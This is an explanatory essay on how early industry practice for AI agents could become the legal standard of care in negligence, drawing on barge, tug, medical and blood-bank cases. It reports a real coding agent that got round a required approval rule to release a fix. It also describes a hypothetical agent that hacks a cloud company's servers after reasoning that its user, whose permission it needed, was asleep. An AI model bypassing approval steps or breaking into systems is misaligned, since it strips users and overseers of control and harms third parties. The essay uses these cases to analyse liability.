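# How early industry practice for AI agents could become the legal standard of care

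## Negligence, reasonable care and AI agents

Negligence is the part of civil law that lets people recover money for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. Most negligence cases depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care. The level of care the law requires is called the standard of care. Usually no statute sets that level in advance, so a court decides it afterwards from the facts of the case, including how others in the same industry were behaving at the time.

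AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf rather than only answering questions. Companies have sold them widely only since about 2025, and courts have decided very little about the harm they do. The practices companies adopt now, such as when an agent must stop and ask permission, may therefore become the evidence judges and juries later use to decide what a careful company would have done.

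### What a claimant must prove

A claimant in negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. These elements are much the same across common law countries, according to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) based on meetings of more than twenty lawyers, academics and company representatives. One participant described a real incident that helps to show how the elements fit together. A company's coding agent had fixed a bug and was ready to put the fix into the live software, but the head of engineering, who had to approve any such change, was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the approval rule and released the fix.

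Suppose (this part is invented) that the fix crashed a hospital's scheduling system, and a patient missed a treatment and became seriously ill. If she sues the software company, she must show that it owed her a duty of care. Courts ask whether harm to someone in her position was foreseeable and whether her connection to the company was close enough. American courts often refuse to find a duty towards strangers whose loss is purely financial. This could rule out many claims over AI agents, because much of the harm agents can cause is financial.

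Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care. The patient would argue that a careful company does not give an agent access to live software when the agent can bypass the approval rule. The company would answer that its rule was sensible and that nobody expected the agent to evade it.

The patient must also prove that the breach caused her illness. This depends on whether she would have had her treatment if the company had taken proper care. The type of harm must have been reasonably foreseeable, but the exact way it came about need not have been. This weakens the defence that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Finally, she must prove damage, meaning an actual loss that a court can value in money.

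In a US negligence case, the judge decides whether a duty existed and instructs the jury on the standard of care, usually in general terms, as what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same circumstances. The jury decides whether the defendant met that standard, whether the failure caused the harm, and how much money the claimant should get. The judge can decide breach only if the evidence is so one-sided that no reasonable jury could disagree. But the judge also rules on what evidence the jury may hear, so a ruling on whether to admit an industry guideline can do much to decide the case. In Singapore, and nearly always in England, a judge decides such a case alone and gives reasons. An American jury gives no reasons, and its verdict does not bind the next jury, so one jury after another can be persuaded by evidence of a practice without any court ever declaring that practice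 to be the law.

### Weighing the cost of a precaution

The best-known account of reasonable care comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside her. Two men from a tug readjusted her lines badly. The whole row broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the bottom of the *Anna C*. Tugs close by had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank with her cargo. Her bargee, the man in charge of her, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before she broke away.

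In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the owner of a barge that had broken away sought full compensation. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, had to decide whether the owner had been careless with its own barge. Earlier cases on absent bargees (the workers who tend barges) conflicted, and Judge Learned Hand thought no general rule was possible because the right level of care depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under his test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

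Suppose a company lets its agent delete customer records without asking anyone. Each year there is a 1% chance of a wrong deletion that would cost customers $5 million. A human approval step, which makes the agent stop until a person permits the next action, would cost $20,000 a year in staff time.

P × L = 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $50,000, which is more than B = $20,000.

On these numbers, leaving out the approval step is negligent, assuming the step would prevent every such accident. If tired reviewers click "approve" without looking and catch only one bad deletion in four, the step saves $12,500 a year and costs $20,000, so the company is not negligent for leaving it out. The existence of a well-known precaution therefore does little to establish whether a company was negligent without evidence of how well the precaution works.

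Hand offered the algebra tentatively, to make the idea clearer, and put no figures into it. He reasoned that crews were constantly moving barges in a crowded wartime harbour, that somebody was likely to do the work carelessly, and that it was fair to expect a bargee aboard during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether a bargee also had to be aboard at night, adding that perhaps the custom of the harbour should settle it.

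The same difficulty arises with agents. The burden of an approval step is much easier to estimate than the probability that a particular agent will do something destructive, particularly when the agent is new and its maker updates the underlying model every few months. Other companies' practices give a court some indirect evidence. If most companies take a precaution, its burden is probably bearable. If none do, the precaution may be a waste of money, or the companies may all be saving money at the expense of strangers, a possibility that Hand had already raised in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats and radios.

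### AI agents and the parties behind them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, over several steps, toward a goal set by a user. Definitions differ slightly. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the term for systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. The planning usually comes from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The tools are mostly ordinary code that lets the model do things such as search the web, change a database or operate a browser. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling on websites.

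When a chatbot drafts a bad email, a person can read it before it goes out, but an agent with access to the mail account can send it without review. An agent's tools largely determine how much damage it can do, and the more often a person checks its work, the more likely someone is to catch a mistake in time.

Any one agent involves several parties. The Singapore group worked through a hypothetical in which Alice uses a personal assistant made by "Company Y". With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. The agent needs a document containing her details, but the cloud company that stores it is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the company's servers. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers become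 victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent classes the hack as the kind of step that requires Alice's permission, then notes that she is asleep and that the class might soon be full.

The table lists who might have prevented this and how, based on IMDA's account of what each party controls. Alice was using the agent for herself, so her case has no deployer, and the deployer row describes businesses in general.

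| Party | What it does | Precautions it could take |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model on which the agent runs | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; test it; disclose its known weaknesses |
| Tool provider | Supplies the code through which the agent acts, here the browser controls | Keep the tool secure; perhaps block sites known to be harmful |
| System provider | Combines model and tools into a product (Company Y) | Test the whole agent; build in human approval steps; warn users about remaining risks |
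| Deployer | Puts an agent to work in its own business | Choose suitable tasks; limit the agent's data and permissions; monitor it |
| User | Gives the agent its goal (Alice) | Give clear instructions; watch what the agent does; refuse bad requests for approval |

One company can fill several of these roles, as when a developer sells a finished agent to the public under its own name. The developer knows the model best but cannot foresee every use of it, while a deployer knows its own business but can do little about the model's underlying behavior. Reasonable care will therefore differ from one party to the next, and an industry practice that sets the standard for developers may be no help in judging a hospital or bank that has bought an agent. Members of the Singapore group disagreed about how to divide responsibility among these parties.

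### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

The word "agent" had a legal meaning long before programmers used it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship of trust in which one person (the principal) and another (the agent) agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Familiar examples are an estate agent selling a house and an employee signing for a delivery.

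Software does not fit this definition, because it cannot agree to anything. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, though Kolt points out that it qualifies this with "at present". A minority of scholars have argued since the 1990s that a sufficiently independent program ought to count as an agent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, add that agency law relies on the threat of lost pay, lawsuits and damages to discipline human agents, and software does not respond to such threats. They also worry that treating software as a legal person would let companies use it to avoid responsibility. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not offer. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and a Canadian tribunal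 rejected the argument in 2024.

An American appeals court has since taken a similar view of agents under a different body of law. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the main federal hacking statute and won a temporary ban on the assistant, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban in August 2026. The statute applies to "whoever" gains access to a computer without permission, and the judges read that word to mean a person, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. In this case that person was the user, not Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court left its ruling in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)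 reported.

The decision is narrow. It concerns the wording of a hacking statute, and *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses that the judges avoided sweeping pronouncements and sent the case back. It also involved an assistant that did what its user asked. Alice's agent did not, so a court could hardly say that she herself broke into the cloud company.

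An employer normally has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes on the job, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. If an AI agent is only a tool, a victim cannot rely on this rule against the company using the agent, and has to show that some person or company was careless in building, setting up or supervising it. The case then depends on the standard of care for those activities.

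### Four things that people call industry standards

The Singapore group assumed that the cloud company in Alice's case had taken "industry-standard cybersecurity measures". That phrase has at least four meanings, and courts treat them differently.

A custom is a practice that is well defined and widely followed in a trade, whether or not anyone has written it down. In 1843, a judge held a schooner liable after it broke loose in a gale in Provincetown Harbor and ran down another ship, even though shipowners there had a custom of leaving moored vessels with nobody aboard. Hand cited the case in his barge opinion. If nearly every company that sells coding agents required approval before an agent deletes a database, that would also be a custom. It would not be a custom if only one company did this, or if several did it in quite different ways.

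A voluntary standard is a written rule or framework, such as Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, that a standards body, agency or trade group issues but no law requires companies to follow. It may describe what companies already do or what its drafters want them to do. In the second case, it can exist for years without reflecting any industry custom.

American courts generally let juries consider the rules a company sets for its own staff as evidence, but do not treat breaking one as negligence in itself. This is partly because a company with strict rules would otherwise be worse off than a company with none. For example, if a retailer's handbook requires a manager to review every purchase an agent makes, and the manager skips a week, someone harmed by a purchase made that week could generally show the jury the handbook, but would not prove negligence just by showing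 that the manager broke the rule.

Of the four, only statutes and regulations are themselves law. In most American states, breaking a safety statute can itself establish breach if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident to that kind of victim. This rule is called negligence per se. Obeying the statute usually does not prove reasonable care, since a court can find that reasonable care required more than the legal minimum.

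A rule can move between these categories. One company's internal policy may spread to its competitors and become a custom, a committee may write the custom down, and a legislature may copy the committee's text into a statute. Nothing guarantees that the rule improves along the way or that anyone checks whether it works. Most of this has yet to happen for AI agents, and the question is which of today's practices could become the measure of reasonable care, and by what steps.

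## How courts treat the custom of a trade

A company sued over a harmful AI agent will often want to tell the jury that its competitors ran their agents the same way. In the nineteenth century, some American courts treated that argument as a complete defence, and at least one thought the jury need not hear it. Since the 1930s, most courts have treated custom as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still decide that the whole trade was careless.

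### Two early answers

The custom defence was strong in Pennsylvania. A railroad there ran on narrow-gauge track, with rails closer together than on the main lines. To carry standard cars, it lifted their bodies on to narrow-gauge wheel assemblies. Where the parts did not fit, workers filled the gap with hardwood blocks fastened with telegraph wire. A brakeman named Titus died in an accident involving one of these cars, and the claim over his death reached the state's supreme court in 1890.

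Witnesses for Titus's side agreed that the railroad regularly moved cars this way, and the defence showed that at least two other narrow-gauge lines did too. In *Titus v. Bradford etc. R*, Justice Mitchell therefore found no negligence. He held that the ordinary usage of the business was the "unbending test of negligence", and even proof of danger would not have made the practice negligent. He did not want juries to "dictate the customs or control the business of the community". The court also rejected the claim because it thought Titus had accepted a risk he understood, having worked on the train for months and before that on the hoist that moved the car bodies.

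Maine's highest court had already ruled the other way in 1884. A contractor named Mayhew was breaking rock 270 feet down a mine and used a platform in the shaft every day. The mine's superintendent had a hole cut in the platform, three feet long and just over two feet wide, with no railing, light or warning. Mayhew fell 35 feet through it. At trial, the judge did not let the company ask the man who cut the hole, a miner for 25 years, whether he had ever seen a railing around one like it.

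Justice Barrows upheld that refusal in *Mayhew v. Sullivan Mining Co*. He wrote that even proof that every mine in history had left such holes unguarded would not have helped the company, because a careless practice is still careless when everyone follows it. He also objected, more narrowly, that a missing railing in another mine meant little unless miners there had cut the hole in similar circumstances, in a platform that people were using and without warning them. He doubted that the company could find a single example.

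Neither state soon changed its rule. In 1897 the Superior Court of Pennsylvania treated *Titus* as binding, and Maine's highest court repeated in *Sawyer v. J. M. Arnold Shoe Co*, a case about factory machinery, that ordinary care "does not depend upon custom". The US Supreme Court took a middle position in *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that common practice may be evidence of what people ought to do, but wrote that "what ought to be done is fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence".

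### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, at about midnight on March 8. The wind rose the next morning and reached gale force before noon. The last barge in each tow began to leak, the pumps failed, and both barges sank off the New Jersey coast after their crews had left.

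The owners of the coal sued the barge company, which sued the tugs. The trial judge found that none of these vessels was seaworthy, meaning fit for the voyage. The barges should have survived a gale of that kind, and the tugs had no working radio to receive forecasts.

A station in Arlington, near Washington, broadcast official weather forecasts at 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. The master of another tow heard the substance of the morning forecast at about noon, saw his barometer falling, and put in at the Breakwater. Three more tows followed him. The evening forecast was worse, with winds becoming "fresh to strong". The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have sheltered had he heard a report like that. He had not heard it because the only radios on the two tugs were the masters' own sets, and those sets were not working.

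The two courts disagreed about whether tugs normally carried radios. The trial judge, Coxe, heard evidence that almost all tugs on that coast had them, according to Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a summary for law students. A witness for the tugs' side said 90% had them and called a radio necessary equipment. On that evidence, the tug company had fallen short of the custom of its trade and would probably have lost even under the Pennsylvania rule.

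Learned Hand heard the appeal in 1932 and found no custom. In his opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's teaching materials, *24 B. Supplemental Chapters*, Hand wrote that only one company supplied its tugs with receivers and that the rest relied on their crews, whose sets were "partly a toy". Coxe seems to have counted tugs that had a radio on board, while Hand counted owners who made sure their tugs had one. A similar disagreement could easily arise over AI agents. Suppose nine in ten programmers run their coding agents in a sandbox (an isolated copy of a system where mistakes do no harm) that they set up themselves. One judge might call that a nearly universal precaution, while another might say that the companies selling the agents have no custom of supplying sandboxes.

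Without a custom to rely on, Hand considered the precaution itself. A suitable radio was cheap, reliable if maintained, and gave a tug warnings it could get no other way. Some owners or masters had thought a radio necessary, and Hand was ready to say "that they were right, and the others too slack". This reasoning is close to the comparison of burden and risk that he expressed as a formula fifteen years later.

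He also wrote, much more broadly, that a whole trade may be slow to adopt new devices, so the courts must decide what care requires, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The case did not require him to go that far, because nobody had shown that tug owners universally did without radios. Lawyers often remember the case as if this had been shown. For example, Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, describe the industry's custom as going without radios, which neither court found. The broad version is still the one that spread. Courts have since relied on the Second Circuit decision in cases that have nothing to do with shipping, including an Ohio appeals court in litigation over a train derailment.

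### Custom as evidence

The American Law Institute adopted much the same rule in section 13 of its *Restatement of the Law, Third, Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010). Following the custom of others in similar circumstances is evidence of care, and departing from it in a way that increases the risk is evidence of negligence, but neither binds the jury. Doctors are the main exception, because in many states the custom of their profession largely sets the standard.

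Judges in California tell jurors that they may consider custom but need not treat it as the standard of care. In a case about barricades on a highway under construction, two experts described how contractors usually placed them. The instruction on that evidence, which Justia reproduces, ended by telling the jury to apply "the standard of care that I have stated to you". In 1982 a California appeals court wrote that jurors may consider custom but that it is "not necessarily controlling on the issue of ordinary care", in a passage quoted by the legal research company Alexi. The state's current pattern instruction on custom, number 413, also tells jurors to ask whether the practice was itself reasonable.

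The change from *Titus* to section 13 matters to a defendant mainly because it affects whether a jury decides the case. Under the Pennsylvania rule, a railroad that proved it had followed the usual practice was entitled to win without going to a jury. Today, an AI company that shows every competitor runs its agents the same way can still face a jury, unless the rest of the evidence is one-sided.

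Custom helps a defendant less when the claim is not for negligence. Some claims over defective products rest on strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the defendant was careless. The California Supreme Court considered such a claim about a vehicle's design in 2018. According to the law firm Severson's summary of the ruling, a manufacturer generally cannot use industry custom to show that it acted reasonably or that its design was safe, because the whole industry may be behind. Custom may still help a jury judge whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Someone harmed by an AI agent therefore has a reason to argue that the agent is a product, though courts have not settled when software counts as one.

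### What a claimant has to prove about a custom

In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco was sliding open the glass door of his bathtub in a Bronx apartment when it shattered and cut him badly. The door was ordinary glass, which looked the same as safety glass, and nobody had told him it wasn't safety glass. A jury valued his injuries at $400,000 and took off 40% for his own carelessness, leaving $240,000. An intermediate court dismissed the claim because the landlords had no earlier warning of the danger. New York's highest court ruled on the case in 1982.

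Trimarco's main evidence was custom. An expert testified that shatterproof materials had been in common use for bathtub enclosures since at least the early 1950s. Safety organisations and federal agencies had published warnings about plain glass in such places. The landlords' own managing agent agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords installing shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass.

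The court held that this evidence was enough to go to a jury. A custom must be fairly well defined and belong to the same line of business, so that the defendant either knew of it or was careless not to know. It need not be universal, and the court set no percentage of businesses that must follow it. The evidence in this case showed about two decades of consistent practice in the local building trade, far longer than any company selling AI agents could yet show.

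Agent companies' practices may also differ in detail. If one company's coding agent asks for approval before every deletion, a second asks only before large deletions, and a third asks only in live systems, a jury could find a shared practice of asking before serious deletions, or no settled practice. A claimant can prove some of these practices from public product manuals, and a company would struggle to explain why it had never read its competitors' manuals. Private practices, such as how often staff review an agent's logs, are harder to prove, and it is harder to blame a defendant for not knowing about them.

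The custom must also concern the danger that caused the harm. A custom of requiring approval before an agent deletes files would be poor evidence for someone whose confidential files the agent had published, because the approval step would not have stopped the publication. Barrows made this narrower point about holes in other mines. In Trimarco's case the warnings had named bathtub enclosures, but the managing agent had described what landlords did when they put in new glass, and Trimarco's door was already there. The court left it to the jury to decide whether cheap safety glass and the growing custom of using it had made an old door unreasonably dangerous.

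The high court agreed with Trimarco about custom but overturned his verdict because of a statute the jury had seen. From July 1973, New York required safety glass in bathroom enclosures, but only in new installations, so the law did not protect him. The trial judge had let the jury see the statute with a warning about its limits. The high court thought it had still prejudiced the landlords and ordered a new trial on liability.

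### Why departing from custom counts for more

The New York court took custom seriously because it reflects the experience and judgement of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others a chance to learn of the safer way. These reasons support a claimant who proves that the defendant ignored a custom much more than they support a defendant who proves that it followed one.

Suppose most companies selling a certain kind of agent require approval before it sends money. A company that omits this step can hardly argue that it is impossible or too expensive for a business like its own, and it probably cannot claim to have never heard of the step.

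If no company requires approval, the defendant has shown only that it was no worse than the others, and the jury still has to work out why none of them required it.

Hurwitz and Lu argue that much of custom's value comes from the learning that accumulates in it, and that the customs of a new technology such as AI cannot hold much of it yet. This is a good reason to discount a defence based on what agent companies have done for a year or two, but a weaker answer to a claimant who shows that competitors had a precaution working, because their use of it proves it was feasible, however recently they adopted it.

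Departing from custom still does not prove negligence. A company might drop the approval step because it has put a low limit on what the agent can spend, which may protect people better than a tired reviewer would. Section 13 allows for this by covering only departures that increase the risk. The company would have to persuade the jury that its substitute worked, probably with expert evidence, while a company that followed the custom would have less to explain. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to advise against an unusual precaution even when it is better.

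### Customers and strangers

Some scholars think courts have gone too far in overriding custom. The best known is Richard Epstein, whose history of custom in tort law, *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992), favours deference to custom, especially where the parties deal with each other by contract. Fifteen years later, *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe* still defended custom in a wide range of tort and contract disputes. The argument is that customers who bear the risk of an accident will pay for any precaution worth more to them than it costs, so a company that offers it will win business. A custom that survives this competition probably reflects a sensible level of care, and a jury looking at one bad accident is unlikely to improve on it.

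Buyers don't have the same reason to pay for strangers' safety as for their own, so a whole industry can leave out a cheap precaution without losing customers.

Judge Posner (1993), in *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated*, applied both halves of this argument to one accident. In April 1988 National Marine tied a barge to a dock on a canal near Chicago. The dock's operator, TDI, received a barge only about once a year, had no maritime staff and was slow to hire a crane. The barge sat there for almost five days, and nobody checked the ropes. They broke, and the barge drifted into another dock and two boats, doing slightly more than $100,000 of damage. The trial judge blamed both companies and made National Marine responsible for two-thirds.

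By custom, the barge owner, National Marine, tied the barge up with enough sound ropes, and the dock operator, TDI, inspected them while it was there. Posner thought this custom deserved a lot of weight in the dispute between the two companies. Both competed on price and faced claims from outsiders if a barge got loose, so they had good reason to divide the work in the cheapest safe way. National Marine could assume that TDI followed the custom unless TDI warned it otherwise. Posner sent the case back and told the trial judge to focus on whether each company had followed the custom, with no obligation to do a cost-benefit analysis "from the ground up". The owners of the damaged boats were in a different position because they did no business with either company, and a custom that suited the barge trade might have ignored losses like theirs.

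The same reasoning could apply between a company that sells agents and a business that uses them. If it is customary for the seller to build in approval requests and for the buyer to have someone read them, a buyer that leaves the requests unread without telling the seller looks much like TDI.

Posner's distinction is influential, but it is not the general rule. The wording of section 13 does not distinguish customers from strangers, and another judge in *Rodi Yachts* agreed with the result but declined to adopt Posner's economic way of dividing fault. *The T.J. Hooper*, the leading authority for overriding custom, fits the theory awkwardly because the barge company had hired the tugs under a towing contract, and the two businesses could have bargained about radios. Solomon, in an article on juries and social norms, proposes a middle course in which courts would presume that custom, statutes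 and the market show what reasonable care is.

The case for deference also depends on customers understanding the risk. A casebook on H2O, an online library of legal teaching materials, raises the question of how custom should matter when one side knows more than the other. Mayhew could not have bargained over a hole nobody had told him about. Titus knew about the wired blocks, though a brakeman in 1890 may have had little choice of employer. Buyers of AI agents may also know less than sellers, since a seller can see failures across all its customers and each customer sees only its own.

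In an invented case, a property company buys an agent that schedules maintenance. Every seller of such agents lets them cancel, without asking anyone, jobs that look like duplicates. One January the agent wrongly cancels a boiler repair. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water does $30,000 of damage to the company's building and $50,000 to the stock of the bookshop next door, which had no part in the sale. The chance of such an accident was 1% a year, and an approval step costing $400 a year in staff time would have prevented it.

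| Whose loss counts | Expected loss per year | Cost of approval step | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property company | 0.01 × $30,000 = $300 | $400 | No |
| Bookshop | 0.01 × $50,000 = $500 | $400 | Yes |
| Both | 0.01 × $80,000 = $800 | $400 | Yes |

A well-informed property company would not pay for the step to protect itself, so sellers unsurprisingly leave it out. If the property company sues the seller, this custom is good evidence that the product offered the level of care its buyers wanted. The evidence is weaker if the seller knew about earlier wrong cancellations and did not disclose them.

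The bookshop had no say in the custom, which developed without taking its $50,000 loss into account. Once a court includes that loss, leaving out the step looks negligent. The shop also avoids one problem from the earlier discussion of duty, because it lost physical property and not only money. It might sue the property company too, which would rely on the same custom, and the shop could give the same answer.

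In both lawsuits the seller could still present the custom to the jury, and the judge would probably give the same instruction about it. The bookshop's lawyer would have to explain why a practice that satisfied every buyer was not good enough for the shop next door.

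## When a profession's custom decides the case

American doctors have long had a stronger defence than tug owners or landlords. In medical malpractice claims, custom was traditionally the standard of care, so a patient had to prove that the doctor departed from what doctors in good standing ordinarily did. A doctor who had followed the usual practice won, even if the jury thought it was a poor one. *Regarded as Competent* (Nikolic, 2026) quotes the leading American treatise on torts, which called this a privilege that the law usually denies to other groups.

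Jurors learn the custom from expert witnesses. Judges in New Jersey tell them not to guess at it (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability*, 2025). When doctors disagree, the rule can protect both groups, because a surgeon who uses an older technique is not negligent if a respectable minority of surgeons still uses it.

Courts let medical custom decide a case mainly because jurors cannot judge a medical technique from scratch, and a bad outcome makes almost any technique look careless. Relying on custom also makes verdicts more predictable and leaves less room for a judge's own biases, as Berz (2026) notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. Another argument is that doctors' customs reflect more than the wish to save money, because doctors need a licence, can lose it for misconduct, and owe their patients duties that a shopkeeper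 does not owe a customer.

Critics answer that medicine's difficulty is a reason to require expert evidence, and that an expert can explain what is wrong with a custom just as well as describe it. Berz adds that the rule discourages doctors from trying something better, much as custom can deter companies from taking unusual precautions. Custom can also change for bad reasons. Doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests, the tests become customary, and other doctors then have to order them to avoid liability.

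### The glaucoma case

In 1959 Barbara Helling saw two eye doctors about her short sight. From 1963 she kept coming back with irritation, which they attributed to her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them, Thomas Carey, measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease that usually causes few symptoms until it has destroyed much of a person's sight. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

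In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 of them had it. The jury found for the doctors, but the Washington Supreme Court reversed. It ruled that failing to give the cheap, harmless and reliable test was negligent as a matter of law, so it did not order a new trial on breach. The court quoted Hand's remark in *The T.J. Hooper* about precautions that a whole trade wrongly neglects.

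The court reasoned that the one young patient in 25,000 with glaucoma deserved the same protection as people over 40, and it never weighed the cost of testing against the benefit. Finding that patient means testing about 25,000 young people. If each test cost $5 (an invented figure), the total would be $125,000, before any repeat tests or follow-up of false alarms. Saving someone's sight may well be worth that, but the answer depends on numbers the court did not have.

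Three justices, in an opinion by Justice Utter, thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call these doctors careless. They would have made the doctors pay without finding them at fault, reasoning that the doctors could easily have prevented the harm and an innocent patient should not bear the loss.

Doctors turned to the state legislature. A 1975 bill would have required patients to prove that their doctor lacked the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession, and a House committee reported that its purpose was to restore the pre-*Helling* rule. Before passing the bill, legislators changed "practiced" to "possessed". Four years later, in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the Washington Supreme Court held that the *Helling* rule survived because of this change, since doctors can possess skill that they don't ordinarily use. Justice Dolliver, in dissent, thought the change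 had not altered the legislature's purpose.

A second statute, covering claims that arose after June 1976, compared the doctor with a "reasonably prudent" provider. A committee had proposed "average", and the Washington Supreme Court, in *Harris v. Groth* (1983), treated the change as deliberate. It held that what doctors actually do is only some evidence of reasonable care. The patient still lost, partly because the jury instruction her lawyer requested did not make clear that the comparison was with a careful eye doctor, not just any careful person.

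Few courts have followed *Helling*. The American Law Institute's drafters later wrote that it had been "roundly criticized" and called "anomalous". Its general principle has been accepted more widely than its result. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, the law professor Philip Peters counts about forty percent of states as using the language of reasonable care for doctors.

### Bolam and Bolitho

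English judges reached a middle position in a different way. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without relaxant drugs or anyone holding him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The patient lost because the court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion, even a minority, accepts the practice as proper.

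*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added a limit. A child had died after nobody inserted a breathing tube, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have inserted one. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, and that experts must have weighed the risks and benefits of the practice they defend. The defendants won on the facts. Berz reports that courts have since used *Bolitho* against doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology when the chance of serious harm was small but it made no sense to ignore it.

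An English judge hearing Helling's case would therefore ask why doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. The rarity of the disease in that age group is at least a reasoned answer, so Helling might well have lost.

### The 2024 Restatement

In May 2024 the American Law Institute approved its first restatement of malpractice law. Section 5 defines reasonable care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers". Customary practice is evidence of what counts as competent. In most cases custom and competent care coincide, because doctors usually practise competently.

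The old rule and section 5 lead to different results when most doctors do something that they themselves regard as deficient. The custom protects those doctors under the old rule but not under section 5. Section 5 also gives more protection to a doctor who tries a sensible innovation, because the test is whether other doctors would think it competent, even if few of them do it.

Jurors still cannot replace professional judgement with their own. In the drafters' example, which is close to *Helling*, a patient loses when she argues without an expert that the test was obviously worth its cost. Section 6 generally requires expert testimony. It also lets a doctor support a finding of proper care with an authoritative practice guideline alone, but does not let a patient prove a breach that way. The drafters reasoned that guidelines often recommend more than competence requires and may describe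 only one of several acceptable methods. Two members of the Institute, Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, attacked this difference as unfair to patients, and *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* answers them.

According to Nikolic, the drafters' commentary on the new rule does not make clear whether a respectable minority's acceptance of a technique still protects a surgeon who uses it when strong evidence shows that it harms patients. Nikolic thinks it should not, because the law defers to doctors on the ground that they know more than jurors, and this reason fails when doctors ignore the evidence. The restatement is also not binding, and many states, including New York, still give custom a central role.

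### HIV and the blood banks

The case closest to the position of AI companies involved an industry that had to set its practice before anyone understood the danger. In May 1983, Susie Quintana had emergency surgery in Cortez, Colorado, for a gunshot wound. She received plasma that United Blood Services, a non-profit blood bank, had collected from a volunteer in April. The donor had HIV, and Quintana developed AIDS.

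Doctors first recognised AIDS in the United States in 1981, and there was still no direct test for it in April 1983. In July 1982 the Centers for Disease Control reported the disease in three people with haemophilia, who depend on blood products. In December it reported the case of a baby who had received many transfusions, one from a donor who later developed AIDS. A meeting of agencies, blood banks and patient groups on 4 January 1983 ended without any recommendation.

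Nine days later the three organisations that collected most of the country's donated blood issued a joint statement calling the evidence of transmission through transfusions inconclusive. They advised blood banks to ask donors about symptoms but not sexual preference, because they thought that question would invade privacy and fail to identify infected donors. They did not recommend surrogate tests, which look for something, such as antibodies to hepatitis B, that is statistically linked to a disease.

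The National Hemophilia Foundation took the opposite view the next day. It wanted makers of a clotting product to question donors directly and to evaluate and adopt surrogate tests. Plasma centres, which pay their donors and sell plasma for manufacture, soon began doing both. In March the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator, recommended that blood banks educate donors and ask about symptoms. United Blood Services followed these recommendations but did not ask donors directly about risk groups or use surrogate tests.

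The blood banks had a serious argument that surrogate tests would waste blood. Trial evidence indicated that the tests would catch 66% to 88% of infected donors but also wrongly flag 2% to 5% of healthy ones. Volunteers gave 13 million units a year, so the blood banks would have thrown away 260,000 to 650,000 good units. Asking donors direct questions would have been much less burdensome. Before the trial, the donor answered a list of questions under oath, including ones about sex with men since 1978 and drug injection, and said that at least one answer would have been yes. It is less certain that the donor would have admitted this to a stranger at a donation centre in 1983.

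United Blood Services argued that it was a medical professional in whole-blood banking, and that plasma centres were a separate industry with their own standard. It argued that meeting its own profession's standard should therefore be conclusive proof of due care. The trial judge agreed that a professional standard applied, but left the jury to decide whether whole-blood banks and plasma centres were one industry.

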